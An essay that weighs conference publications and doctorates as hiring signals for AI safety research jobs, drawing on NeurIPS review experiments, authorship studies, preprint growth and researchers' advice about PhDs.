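A university hiring committee looks first at a candidate's papers. A safety team could do the same if a strong publication record predicted good safety research in a company. That would require conferences to accept good papers more often than bad ones, and employers to be able to tell what the candidate contributed. Writing papers would also have to use the skills the job needs, and be hard enough that weak researchers couldn't easily produce a similar record. All four assumptions are partly true, but the last is becoming less true every year.

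### Whether conferences pick the better papers

NeurIPS has tested its own reviewing twice. In the first test, in 2014, the organisers picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that both reviewed, or 26%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it only about half the time.

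The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If both had chosen papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. A paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first one rejected. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of a paper's quality, but much weaker evidence than most people's CVs imply.

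The two committees agreed even less on special honours. They chose 29 and 25 papers for a talk or a "spotlight", and only three papers were on both lists. In 26 cases, one committee wanted to make a paper a spotlight and the other rejected it.

Some of this disagreement is less worrying because many of the papers were borderline. The overall disagreement rate falls to 16% if near-identical verdicts count as agreement. Some authors replied properly only to the committee that liked their paper more, which may have slightly distorted the result.

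Nobody has rerun the experiment since 2021, although NeurIPS has grown considerably. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) calls the pace of growth unprecedented and reports 21,575 valid main-track submissions that year. The closest thing to a replication is an estimate in Huang's *The Review Lottery* (2026), which used nine years of public ICLR reviews to measure how much reviewers of the same paper differed and to simulate a second committee. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear sign of an increase over time. But when Huang tested the method on the 2021 experiment, it predicted 22% disagreement, while the actual figure was 27% excluding withdrawn papers, so the true rate at ICLR may also be higher than estimated.

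This noise matters most for people with short records. Suppose several students each submit three decent papers, each with a 50% chance of acceptance. On average, one student in eight will get all three accepted, and one in eight will get none. An employer comparing those two records would think one student was much stronger, even though they are equally good.

Students can resubmit, and after three rounds only one such paper in eight would still be unpublished. But three rounds can take more than a year, which is too long for someone applying for jobs this autumn. Resubmitting also helps weak papers. A paper with a 15% chance each time has a better than even chance of being accepted within five attempts, so a long list of papers is partly evidence of persistence.

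Cortes and Lawrence also looked at how the 2014 papers fared over the next seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with how often the papers were later cited. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores were weakly associated with more citations. One rejected paper was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones.

Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any relationship between scores and citations harder to detect, and citations measure popularity as well as quality. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than ranking good ones. Cortes and Lawrence warn against judging researchers by counting their papers at top conferences, especially early in a career. An employer can reasonably treat one accepted paper as a sign of competent work, but shouldn't read much into the difference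 between two papers and four.

### Who did the work

By the 2010s, only 7% of computer science papers had a single author, according to *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025). For the rest, a reader has to guess which author did what.

Pei and colleagues found a way to estimate who wrote which parts of a joint paper. Many scientists write papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that lets them define their own shorthand commands, and they tend to reuse these commands for years. If a command in a joint paper also appears in one author's earlier papers, that author probably wrote the passage. In a paper by Huber and Lindner, eight commands matched Huber's earlier work and 40 matched Lindner's, so the method gives Lindner five-sixths of the credit.

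In computer science, the first author usually contributes the most, and contributions shrink down the list. Across the sciences, first authors tend to concentrate on the methods and experiments, while last authors, who are usually senior, tend to concentrate on the introduction and discussion. This suggests that a first-author paper is better evidence that someone can carry out research than that they can choose what to research, since the idea may have come from the professor listed last.

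The method tracks writing, mainly of equations, so it can't show who wrote the code or fixed a failed training run. Employers most want to know what people publishing their first papers contributed, but the method underestimates those contributions because there are no commands from earlier papers to trace.

Suppose Ana is first author on both her NeurIPS papers, and the labmate who got her experiments running is third. An employer who judges by author order will overrate Ana's engineering and underrate the labmate's. From a company paper with 40 authors, an outsider can learn almost nothing about the people in the middle of the list.

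Some journals print statements of who did what, but the authors write these themselves, and the senior author often has the final say. An interviewer can learn more by asking about a detail that only the person responsible would know, such as why the third experiment used a different model. Candidates can help by adding a line under each paper on their CV saying what they did.

### What papers exercise and what they don't

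Someone who has led a good paper has turned a vague idea into a question they could answer with an experiment, and defended the answer to sceptical readers. Safety teams need both skills, but a company often needs a different kind of answer from the kind that gets a paper accepted at a conference.

A hypothetical monitor watches an AI agent and raises an alarm when the agent does something harmful. It catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the best earlier monitor caught 85% with the same false alarm rate, this is a good result and may well make a paper. But if one action in 10,000 is harmful when real customers use the agent, the monitor will raise more than 100 false alarms for every real one, and the staff who check them will soon stop paying attention. Somebody has to cut the false alarms, keep the monitor fast and cheap to run, and make it work inside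 the company's own systems. Most of that work wouldn't interest a reviewer looking for new ideas.

Academic and company researchers also treat code differently. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared papers and their code in four areas of AI and found that the two groups still work in very different ways. Earlier research that Houssard reviews suggests this is because academics mostly use code to get papers published, while company researchers can build a reputation on the code itself. The same research found that much of the code academics share is badly maintained and often doesn't run. Teams that mixed the two groups worked more like companies and did better with both their papers and their code. Writing a paper with company researchers may therefore be better preparation for a company job than writing one entirely inside a university, though stronger researchers may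 also be more likely to get such collaborations.

A publication record also leaves out every project that someone sensibly abandoned. A researcher with the taste to drop a hopeless idea after two weeks has nothing to put on a CV, while one who spends a year making it publishable gets a paper.

### Papers are getting cheaper

Writing a paper used to take so long that few weak researchers could build up a long list, but AI has changed this. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Authors who started using language models to help with their writing then posted about 36% more papers on arXiv, the largest preprint site, than similar authors who didn't.

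That figure excludes the core AI fields, where the number of papers was growing quickly anyway. It is also only a correlation, and people may start using AI tools just as they become busier. But the data stop in June 2024, before AI could do much more than help with writing, so the effect today is probably larger.

Good writing has also become a worse guide to good research. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to get through peer review if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with its help. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that reviewers will rely on the author's reputation and university instead. A hiring manager with a thousand applications will be tempted to do the same.

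In October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its checks. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complained of more "thin papers of narrow scope" and of researchers splitting one study into several papers.

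The cap applies only to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid it by taking turns submitting. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. One month is too short to judge the policy, but it hasn't yet stopped the rise.

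If a good researcher and a careless one can both produce six papers a year, an employer has to read the papers to tell them apart. This is true even if the flood of papers isn't bad for science, and there is a fair case that it isn't. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv is now limiting science to the pace of its volunteer moderators, and that someone who uses AI to get from a question to a result in days is still doing human science, because a person chooses the questions and judges the results.

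AI may lead even good researchers to put less care into each paper. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI makes researchers' time more valuable. If AI mainly helps them find the best projects, they become choosier about which ones to develop. If it mainly speeds up analysis and writing, they may publish a larger share of what they start. In both cases, they become less willing to improve a result that is already publishable, because they could make better use of the time. This is theory, but it fits arXiv's complaint about thin papers.

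If AI makes papers easier to write, a paper becomes a worse hiring signal only if weak candidates start to catch up with strong ones. In the earlier made-up example, a conference paper tripled the odds that a candidate would do well, because 60% of the strong candidates had one and only 20% of the weak ones did. If AI raises those shares to 80% and 50%, a paper multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

Peer review doesn't catch every problem. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes invented references that reviewers failed to notice. The count comes from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-generated text. A fake reference shows that nobody checked it, though the experiment may still be sound. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves. It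 explained that AI-written papers put the review system at acute risk (NeurIPS, 2026).

### How the companies publish

Much of the companies' safety research never goes to a conference. When they release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI also post research on their websites. A system card can include months of a researcher's best work without identifying which part was theirs, so a researcher moving between companies may have little public evidence of several years of good work.

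These habits also make it hard to compare companies with universities. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tried this for generative AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, using papers from January 2020 to March 2025. They started from OpenAlex, a large public database, but it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's research from the companies' websites. This gave them 9,439 papers from five companies and six American universities, and they used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability.

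The study divides the credit for joint papers. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company gets half a paper and half the citations. These are some of the results for all generative AI research, including work that has nothing to do with safety:

| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (with the rest of Google) | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
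| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The pattern is similar for safety and reliability. The universities wrote about twice as many papers as the companies (795 to 383, before dividing the credit), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations than any of the six universities.

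The difference in citations doesn't show that company researchers are several times better. A paper about a model that millions of people use will attract citations from people who study that model. The totals also depend heavily on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to be missing one OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and including it would raise the company's total by more than 70%. They counted research blog posts but left out system cards, so the figures omit some of the companies' most important safety work. The "safety and reliability" category also includes research on bias, which the safety teams mostly don't do.

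The paper counts are more useful to a job applicant than the citations. Anthropic had the equivalent of 62 papers in just over five years, fewer than a tenth as many as Stanford. People at Anthropic are used to seeing important research appear as a web page, so they have less reason than a professor to care where an applicant's work was published. Professors will still care, which matters to anyone who may want to return to a university.

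### The case for papers

A paper still has some advantages over other evidence. Anyone can read it and try to repeat the experiment, while only the employer who receives a private reference can see it. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so an employer can read the criticisms and the authors' replies. An employer would probably learn more from ten minutes of reading those than from the name of the conference.

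Publishing is also fairly open to people without connections. Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 didn't see authors' names, so an unknown engineer in Nairobi could be judged on the same terms as a student at Stanford. Posting a preprint has become harder for outsiders, though. Gault reports that since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author, when a university email address used to be enough. Outsiders can still submit to a conference without an endorsement.

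Finishing a paper is useful evidence about a candidate, because many people can start an interesting project but far fewer run a missing comparison, discover that it weakens the main result, and rewrite the paper to admit it. AI can do much of the typing, but someone still has to decide which comparisons the paper needs.

There is also a little direct evidence in favour of papers. In the MATS data, reviewers' scores for publications were the most consistent predictor of mentors' ratings, but those ratings cover a few months in a mentorship programme, not a job at a company. A better test, which the companies have the records to run, would compare the papers safety researchers had when hired with how well they did over the next three years.

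A paper helps most when an employer has little other evidence that a candidate can do research. Ben has written excellent code but done no research, so one careful paper would answer the main doubt about him. A paper also helps a doctoral student whose supervisor is unknown to the safety teams, because the student lacks a reference they trust, which would count for more than a paper. A few jobs also require a paper.

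Ana would gain much less from a third NeurIPS paper. Employers can already see that she can get research published, and their doubts will be about her engineering. She would do better to spend those months getting her own experiments to run without the labmate's help.

Ben shouldn't wait for a conference's decision before he applies, because a committee could easily reject a good paper the first time. He can send the draft and the code with his application so the team can judge the work directly.

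## The doctorate as a credential and as training

A doctorate might help someone get a safety job in two ways. As a credential, it may lead an employer to read the rest of the CV more carefully. As training, it may have made the student a better researcher. A student can get the training without finishing the degree, and some people with the degree learned very little.

### The share of staff with PhDs

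Anthropic says that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, that about half had no machine learning experience before they joined, and that plenty of its people never went to college.

These figures cover the whole company, and the safety teams could look very different. Suppose, as an invented example, that Anthropic has 2,000 technical staff, of whom 1,000 have PhDs and 100 work on safety. Anthropic could fairly say that "about half" its technical staff have PhDs whether everyone on the safety teams has one or nobody does. The share among the other staff would be 47% in the first case and 53% in the second.

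The two halves also overlap by an unknown amount. A physicist with a doctorate who had never trained a model belongs to both. Many of the people without machine learning experience may have spent years doing research in another science, so the figure is less encouraging to a beginner than it looks.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to publish a comparable figure. Author lists on safety papers give people's employers but not their degrees. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers about 2,300 safety papers. Google DeepMind led 42 of them and had authors on 107, while OpenAI had authors on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Calculating the share of PhDs would require looking up every author's education, and nobody seems to have published such a count.

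In smaller samples, the share of researchers who have started a doctorate depends mostly on who happens to be included. Of the eleven researchers interviewed for *How to become an AI safety researcher*, three had dropped out of a doctorate, and nearly all the others had one or were working on one. Around the same time, only one of eight researchers at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had started a doctorate, compared with five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit.

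### Why half could be a lot or a little

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a safety team, and it hires ten with PhDs and ten without. The table shows how each group's hire rate changes with the number of applicants who had PhDs.

| Applicants with PhDs | Hire rate with a PhD | Hire rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10 of 300 (3.3%) | 10 of 700 (1.4%) |
| 500 | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| 700 | 10 of 700 (1.4%) | 10 of 300 (3.3%) |

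None of the three companies publishes the share of its applicants who have PhDs, which would show which row applies. The nearest public figure is from *Overview & Outlook* (2026), a pay survey by the recruitment firm Burtch Works, in which about 24% of AI professionals had PhDs. If the same share of a team's applicants had PhDs, and half of its hires did, the team would be hiring PhD holders at about three times the rate of other applicants.

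But applicants for research jobs at Anthropic are probably more likely to have doctorates than AI professionals in general, and if half of them do, the advantage disappears. The survey's results also look a bit unstable, since the share of AI professionals with only a bachelor's degree rose from 8% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Perhaps a different mix of people answered.

Even the correct row wouldn't show the effect of the degree itself. In the top row, PhD holders do more than twice as well as the others. But suppose the team ignores degrees and hires 5% of the people with a strong research record and nobody else. If 200 of the 300 PhD holders and 200 of the other 700 people have such a record, the team hires ten from each group. That gives exactly the rates in the top row, although the degree itself made no difference to anyone's chances.

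A student could still have a good reason to do a doctorate in that example. Two-thirds of the PhD holders had a strong record, compared with two-sevenths of the others. The doctorate helped them a great deal as training if it gave them that record, but not if universities simply admit people who would have built one anyway.

### The degree as a credential

The safety teams used to care more about doctorates. In 2018 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, recommended a PhD in machine learning to anyone in a position to do one. He said the technical safety team most lacked people with that degree or equivalent experience (Wiblin and Harris, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, 2018).

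Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda, who has no PhD, was much less keen on doctorates in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said PhDs often don't matter that much if someone has a good research record. He considers a paper a "portable credential", worth the same whether its author was at a prestigious university or working alone. But readers are busy, and a doctorate from a well-known lab makes them more likely to spend time on the work, so the degree seems to help most before anyone has read the papers.

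Nanda's hiring is better evidence than his opinion. He had recently hired Josh Engels, a doctoral student in interpretability, and persuaded him to leave his programme a few years early. A manager who cared about the degree itself would have waited for Engels to finish. However, Engels had already done research as a doctoral student that Nanda considered fantastic. His case is evidence against the doctorate's value as a credential and, if anything, slight evidence for its value as training.

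OpenAI's public position is similar. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, ranks agency and adaptability above a PhD in AI, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Executives Look For These 3 Key Traits in New Hires*. But he said this on a company podcast, where it is easy to say, and he was talking about OpenAI as a whole. In February 2026 the company was advertising a job in its research department titled *Research Scientist, PhD*, so parts of OpenAI still sort candidates by degree. Some Google DeepMind scientist postings also still list a PhD, with practical experience as an alternative.

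A PhD matters more as a credential outside the companies. Universities require one of professors. According to *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (Chughtai, 2024), government agencies also rely on the credential more than small start-ups do, because many agencies can't judge technical ability directly. A student who is certain of working at Anthropic gains little from this, but few students can be sure they will work there.

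### The case for a doctorate as training

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a March 2024 essay by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, gives the fullest argument for doing a doctorate. The opinions are mainly those of Gleave, who finished a PhD at Berkeley in 2022 and founded FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit.

Gleave thinks a PhD is usually the best preparation for becoming a research lead, and that AI safety is short of leads. But he doesn't think most people in the field should do a PhD. Someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a great team, and a doctorate is of limited use for jobs in communications or operations.

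The argument starts with the claim that people learn to choose research questions by trying many projects and seeing which ones work, since people who only have ideas rarely get far in a technical field. Testing one idea can easily take six months, so a person working alone can test roughly ten in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell within minutes whether an idea is promising. A student who brings the mentor one idea a week gets more than 200 opinions in the same five years, and can ask for the reasons behind each one.

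These verdicts are only predictions, though, so a student who learns to reproduce them will also reproduce the mentor's mistakes. Gleave suggests learning how as many good researchers as possible would judge an idea, including other professors and senior students. Their judgements will conflict, and students who can see why, and who start to disagree with their own supervisor, are on their way to becoming research leads.

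Universities also give students time. Gleave thinks three to five years of funding is enough to try at least two ambitious agendas. Supervisors have a reason to help, because other academics judge them partly by how well their students do.

He thinks the usual alternatives each lack freedom, good mentoring or both. Independent researchers have freedom but no mentor, and most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, which few good researchers can spare for someone outside their organisation. Research contributors at companies have colleagues to learn from, but they mostly carry out other people's ideas. Many safety nonprofits have fixed their agendas in advance, and their staff are often too junior to be good mentors.

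Gleave says a PhD has a better track record than most alternatives, but he gives no figures. He points out that most research leads at the companies seem to have doctorates, though there are prominent exceptions, including Nanda. Many of the leads with doctorates started their careers when a PhD was closer to compulsory, as Leike's 2018 advice suggests, so the pattern may reflect past hiring more than the value of the training. Gleave's explanation of how people learn is the stronger part of his argument, and it depends almost entirely on having a good mentor.

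### A bad experience in Germany

In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a researcher who quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany argues against doing one. A project can run for months or years before anyone knows whether it worked. Students often work alone, with perhaps one meeting a week, and a supervisor with many students may not know much about each one's subject. Companies and nonprofits tend to offer more frequent check-ins and a team to learn from.

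Gleave recommends a doctorate because the feedback is fast, and the former student advises against one because it's slow, but they mean different kinds of feedback. Gleave means a mentor's opinions of ideas, which can arrive every week, while the former student means results, which take just as long at a university as anywhere else. If the mentor's opinions are good, a student doesn't need to wait for so many results. Gleave's argument doesn't apply to a student whose supervisor knows little about the topic, because that student has only the results to learn from.

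The former student accepts a lot of this, writing in the essay that a great mentor matters more than the type of institution and that building research taste is a good reason to do a PhD. The former student also warns that the essay's arguments may not hold outside Germany.

### Supervisors

Good researchers aren't necessarily good supervisors. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the most famous researchers are often the worst supervisors, because they have no time for their students or never learned to be patient with them. He has also heard of supervisors who delay their students' graduation to get more work out of them.

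Some critics in AI safety make a harsher objection, that many doctorates teach bad methods of inference, reward writing that sounds clever over writing that is clear, and make people possessive about ideas. In some labs the pressure to publish encourages fraud. These critics think a student who can't find an honest supervisor doing high-quality work would learn more about research in almost any other job.

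Defenders of the doctorate agree that such labs exist and that students should avoid them, but they argue that even an ordinary programme teaches students habits such as comparing a new method with a sensible baseline, repeating a training run from different random starting points, and reporting how uncertain the result is. Safety research by people without a PhD or a close mentor often lacks these checks. Students also learn from labmates, classes and reviewers, and plenty of people with poor supervisors have done fine.

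These habits are valuable, and the honesty experiment described earlier needed all three. It would have been worthless without the second copy of the model for comparison. But learning to repeat a training run doesn't take five years. The reply is a good answer to the claim that almost any job beats a mediocre doctorate, but that doesn't make it a good reason to start a doctorate. It's also hard to know how much the programmes contribute to their students' success, since universities select people who were already likely to do well.

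An applicant needs to find out what a supervisor is like before accepting an offer. Gleave and colleagues suggest asking how good the person is as a researcher and as a mentor, how interested they are in AI safety, and how much freedom their students have. An applicant can judge only the supervisor's research from published papers, so Nanda recommends talking candidly to current students about how much time they get and what they would change. He would trust students' criticism over a supervisor's great reputation.

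A contributor to *AI safety applying to graduate studies* thinks applicants put too much weight on finding a supervisor who works explicitly on safety. A safety paper can differ from an ordinary one mostly in its framing of the problem, so a good adviser with interesting students may be the better choice.

### Freedom and choice of topic

Even Nanda, who jokes about not having wasted five years on a PhD, thinks doctorates are often better than company jobs for people who want to set new research agendas. Doctoral students can work on more or less what they like, while company managers tend to allow less freedom.

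How much freedom a student gets depends on the funding and the supervisor. Some professors hire students for a specific project they have won a grant for, and those students may have no more choice than an employee. Other students are officially free to choose their research, but have a supervisor who dislikes most of their ideas. The former student in Germany also points out that professors have to please grant committees, which draws many of them to the same fashionable subjects. A lack of freedom is the easiest problem to avoid, because an applicant can ask about it in advance.

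Gleave says that many people waste the freedom of a doctorate on safe, incremental work. *How to do a PhD in AI safety*, written by someone still doing one, says that students get very little instruction on how to do a doctorate. It recommends writing a personal research agenda that differs from the supervisor's, setting aside at least a day for the first draft, and sticking to one main project and one side project at a time. Someone who wrote two good papers on questions that a professor handed over has had little practice at choosing research questions, which is what a doctorate is supposed to teach best. If that is how Ana, the invented student, got her NeurIPS papers, she isn't much closer to being a research lead than a company engineer would be.

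Doctoral students may also choose topics that don't matter. Gleave admits that a PhD does very little to teach people to judge whether a result would make AI safer, because universities mostly don't reward that skill. The former student describes academics who stare at a wall, invent a problem and spend years on it. People inside a company hear about real failures as they happen and learn what evidence would change a decision-maker's mind.

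Some research doesn't need that information. Fundamental work may take a decade to become useful, and a company worried about its next model has little reason to pay for it. For other research, students can get some of that information by interning on a safety team or spending time at an office that safety researchers share.

The research topic may also become obsolete before the student finishes. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)* warns that a problem worth four years of work today might be solved by a bigger model halfway through the degree. It recommends problems likely to stay relevant, such as evaluation, data and safety. A student can limit the damage by changing topic, unless their funding depends on the original one.

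### Compute and access to models

Academics can't afford to train models comparable to the companies' best, and they usually can't inspect the inner workings of those models either. Some safety research, such as studying how a new training method changes a frontier model, is therefore possible only at a company that has one.

The former student called universities' limited computing power a medium-sized problem. University researchers can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then someone with more computing power has to like the result enough to try it on a large one. Interpretability, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the design of new tests are less affected. Still, the former student regularly dropped ideas because there didn't seem to be enough computing power to pursue them.

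*How to do a PhD in AI safety* suggests researching ways around the obstacle. That's good advice when a cheaper method would be useful in itself, but it doesn't help someone whose question is about the largest models.

Independent researchers are usually worse off than doctoral students, who can at least use their university's computers. Fellows may be better off than doctoral students for a while, because the roughly $15,000 a month that Anthropic provides for each fellow's computing is probably more than many doctoral students could spend. But a fellowship, unlike a job, doesn't usually give researchers access to a company's own models.

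### Isolation, mental health and pay

Both sides agree that doctorates are often bad for students' well-being. The former student was unhappy, saw the same in others, and blames hard problems, solitary work, little management and a review process that seems close to random. Gleave and colleagues call graduate students' mental health notoriously bad.

They disagree about how PhD students compare with other researchers. Gleave suspects that independent researchers and the staff of some alignment nonprofits do about as badly, because trying to create something new without much feedback is stressful anywhere. He accepts that people in more structured jobs are often happier. If he's right, part of the misery comes with learning to lead research, and a different employer wouldn't remove it. Loneliness is easier to fix, because a student can choose a lab where people work together or a city with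 other safety researchers.

Universities are connected to the wider AI safety field. In *What holds AI safety together*, a group of social science PhD students mapped co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that universities were the most central institutions and that the frontier companies were surprisingly insular, though the students were still asking readers to check their data. A university can be central because of a few well-connected professors, even if most of its students have no contacts in the field.

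In the larger set of 2,300 papers, however, Google DeepMind staff co-wrote 65 papers that another organisation led, so they work with outsiders fairly often. A doctoral student on one of those projects could get a reference that a safety team trusts.

Doctoral students earn far less than engineers at AI companies, but how much the difference affects them depends on what they did before. Gleave observes that going straight from an undergraduate degree to a PhD feels like getting richer, while someone who leaves an industry job takes a massive pay cut. He still thinks a year or two as a research contributor before a PhD can be a good start, because people learn engineering faster in a company, but he advises anyone planning this to live on a strict budget while working. One reader of *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* replied that for someone without a doctorate, doing one is the easiest way to get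 research funding. That's a strong argument for a person choosing between a stipend and a series of short grants, but a weaker one for Ben, the invented engineer, who already has a well-paid job.

### What a job or a fellowship can teach instead

Nanda's account of research skills helps show which ones take years to learn. People find out within minutes or hours whether their code works. It takes days or weeks to learn whether an experiment was well designed, weeks or months to learn whether a direction was promising, and months to learn whether the whole project was a good idea. He advises beginners to learn the skills with faster feedback before worrying about research taste.

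The table uses one plausible waiting time for each of the slower skills and shows how often someone could try, see the result and try again.

| Skill | Time to find out | Attempts in a four-month fellowship | Attempts in a five-year doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing an experiment | 1 week | 17 | 260 |
| Choosing a direction within a project | 6 weeks | 3 | 43 |
| Choosing a project | 6 months | Fewer than 1 | 10 |

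A fellow who runs seventeen experiments with a good mentor should learn a lot about designing them. But fellows at Anthropic pick from a list of ideas that mentors pitch, so they don't get even one full attempt at choosing a project, which is too little to learn how to do it. A fellowship can therefore replace the early part of a doctorate fairly well, but it can hardly replace the later part.

Fellows may get better supervision than doctoral students, but for a shorter time. Nanda takes about eight MATS participants at a time, puts them in pairs and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, or about 20 hours over three months. A doctoral student with one good hour a week gets that much in five months and more than 200 hours in five years. A student whose supervisor has no time for students might get less than 20 hours in the whole five years.

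A company job can last as long as a doctorate and allow as many attempts at research, so its value as training depends on whether the employee gets to choose anything. Nanda says he gives his own team some research autonomy, partly because his life is easier if they become great researchers. Other teams, he says, may want someone who just does engineering or works on a fixed agenda. He thinks the differences between teams usually matter more than the difference between industry and academia.

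Some people in the field go further and think five years as a research engineer teaches research at least as well as most PhDs. One engineer with no undergraduate degree published papers alone, joined OpenAI, and has since explored their own research directions with regular advice from a manager. They describe their case as quite unusual, but it shows that a company can provide the whole training, including the part Gleave thinks companies are worst at.

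OpenAI also runs a six-month residency for people who are new to AI. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that the programme takes about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience, pays at an annual rate of $210,000 and has no formal education requirement. Nearly every resident who performs well gets a full-time offer, and by July 2025 everyone with an offer had accepted. Lazarus doesn't report how many residents don't perform well enough to get one.

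OpenAI's residency isn't specific to safety, and OpenAI expects residents to already be as good at maths and programming as its full-time staff. A neuroscientist with a doctorate could meet that standard and then learn about AI in six months, in which case the residency would add to the doctorate rather than replace it.

### Applying as a fallback

Many people finish a mentorship programme without a job. Chughtai advises them to apply for a PhD even if they aren't sure they want one. The applications take a few days to a few weeks of work and cost around $80 each, and someone who applies in December doesn't have to start until the following autumn. By then they may have a job, or a clearer idea of what they want. Chughtai did this himself after a safety programme and about a year of technical work. He got a few good offers but was still not certain he would take one.

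He mainly compares a doctorate with independent research, which many people do after a programme ends. A PhD offers about the same freedom, along with an adviser, some colleagues and several years of stable funding. His argument is convincing for that comparison, but he doesn't claim that a doctorate is better than a good job.

Safety jobs for beginners are scarce. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations in June 2026, of which only 6%, or about four, were accessible to people early in their careers. More than 2,000 people were due to finish safety fellowships that year. The count of roles leaves out the frontier companies and unadvertised jobs, and it includes non-research jobs.

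Good machine learning PhD programmes are also very competitive, which makes them a less dependable fallback. Applicants need evidence of research ability and strong letters from established researchers, much as they do for jobs on safety teams. Someone who couldn't get a job for lack of a trusted reference may be turned down for a PhD for the same reason. Recent fellows are in a better position than most applicants, since they have usually just finished a project under a mentor who can write about it.

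A less selective programme may take them, but Chughtai says it might offer "freedom and funding" without much support. Most of Gleave's argument would then not apply, because it depends on weekly advice from an excellent researcher. Chughtai still thinks such a programme is better than independent research for most people. The former student in Germany also considers a lack of better options a respectable reason to do a PhD, and argues that the university might otherwise give the place to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation that loses one candidate will hire another who cares about it.

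For some people, a doctorate is also a way into the country where the jobs are. In 2024, someone replying to Chughtai's post wrote that studying in the United States is among the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work there, though the rules may have changed since. If that is still true, a funded American PhD could be a better option for the engineer in Nairobi than the Anthropic Fellows Program, which wouldn't sponsor her visa.

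## Whether to start, finish or leave a doctorate

Josh Engels left his doctorate early because Neel Nanda wanted to hire him at Google DeepMind. Most students decide with less information. Finishing a doctorate might get them better work later, but it takes years they could spend working on safety, and those years may matter most if AI keeps improving quickly.

### A model with invented numbers

Suppose Ana, the invented student with two NeurIPS papers, has two years of her doctorate left. If she leaves now, she has a 60% chance of a safety job where she does one unit of useful work a year for ten years. If she finishes, she has a 70% chance of one where she does 1.3 units a year for eight years.

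If a year's work is worth the same whenever she does it, finishing the doctorate is clearly better. But by 2034 AI might do the research, or the decisions her research could have influenced might already have been made. Suppose that work loses 30% of its value with each year of delay. Her first year then counts as 1, her second as 0.7, her third as 0.49 and so on. The ten years add up to 3.24 instead of 10, and the last eight add up to 1.54.

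| Assumption | Leaving now | Finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| Work loses no value with delay | 0.6 × 1 × 10 = 6.0 | 0.7 × 1.3 × 8 = 7.3 |
| Work loses 30% a year | 0.6 × 1 × 3.24 = 1.9 | 0.7 × 1.3 × 1.54 = 1.4 |
| Work loses 30% a year, and each doctoral year is worth 0.3 | 1.94 | 1.40 + 0.3 + 0.21 = 1.91 |

The two options are about equal when work loses 15% of its value each year. The last row also counts the research that doctoral students do, which turns a clear advantage for leaving into almost a tie. A credit of 0.3 might be right for a thesis on detecting deception in language models, but a thesis on recommending films probably deserves none.

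Every number here except the two years is a guess, and many doctoral students have misjudged that figure too. The 1.3 is especially doubtful, because nobody has measured how much finishing a doctorate improves people's safety research.

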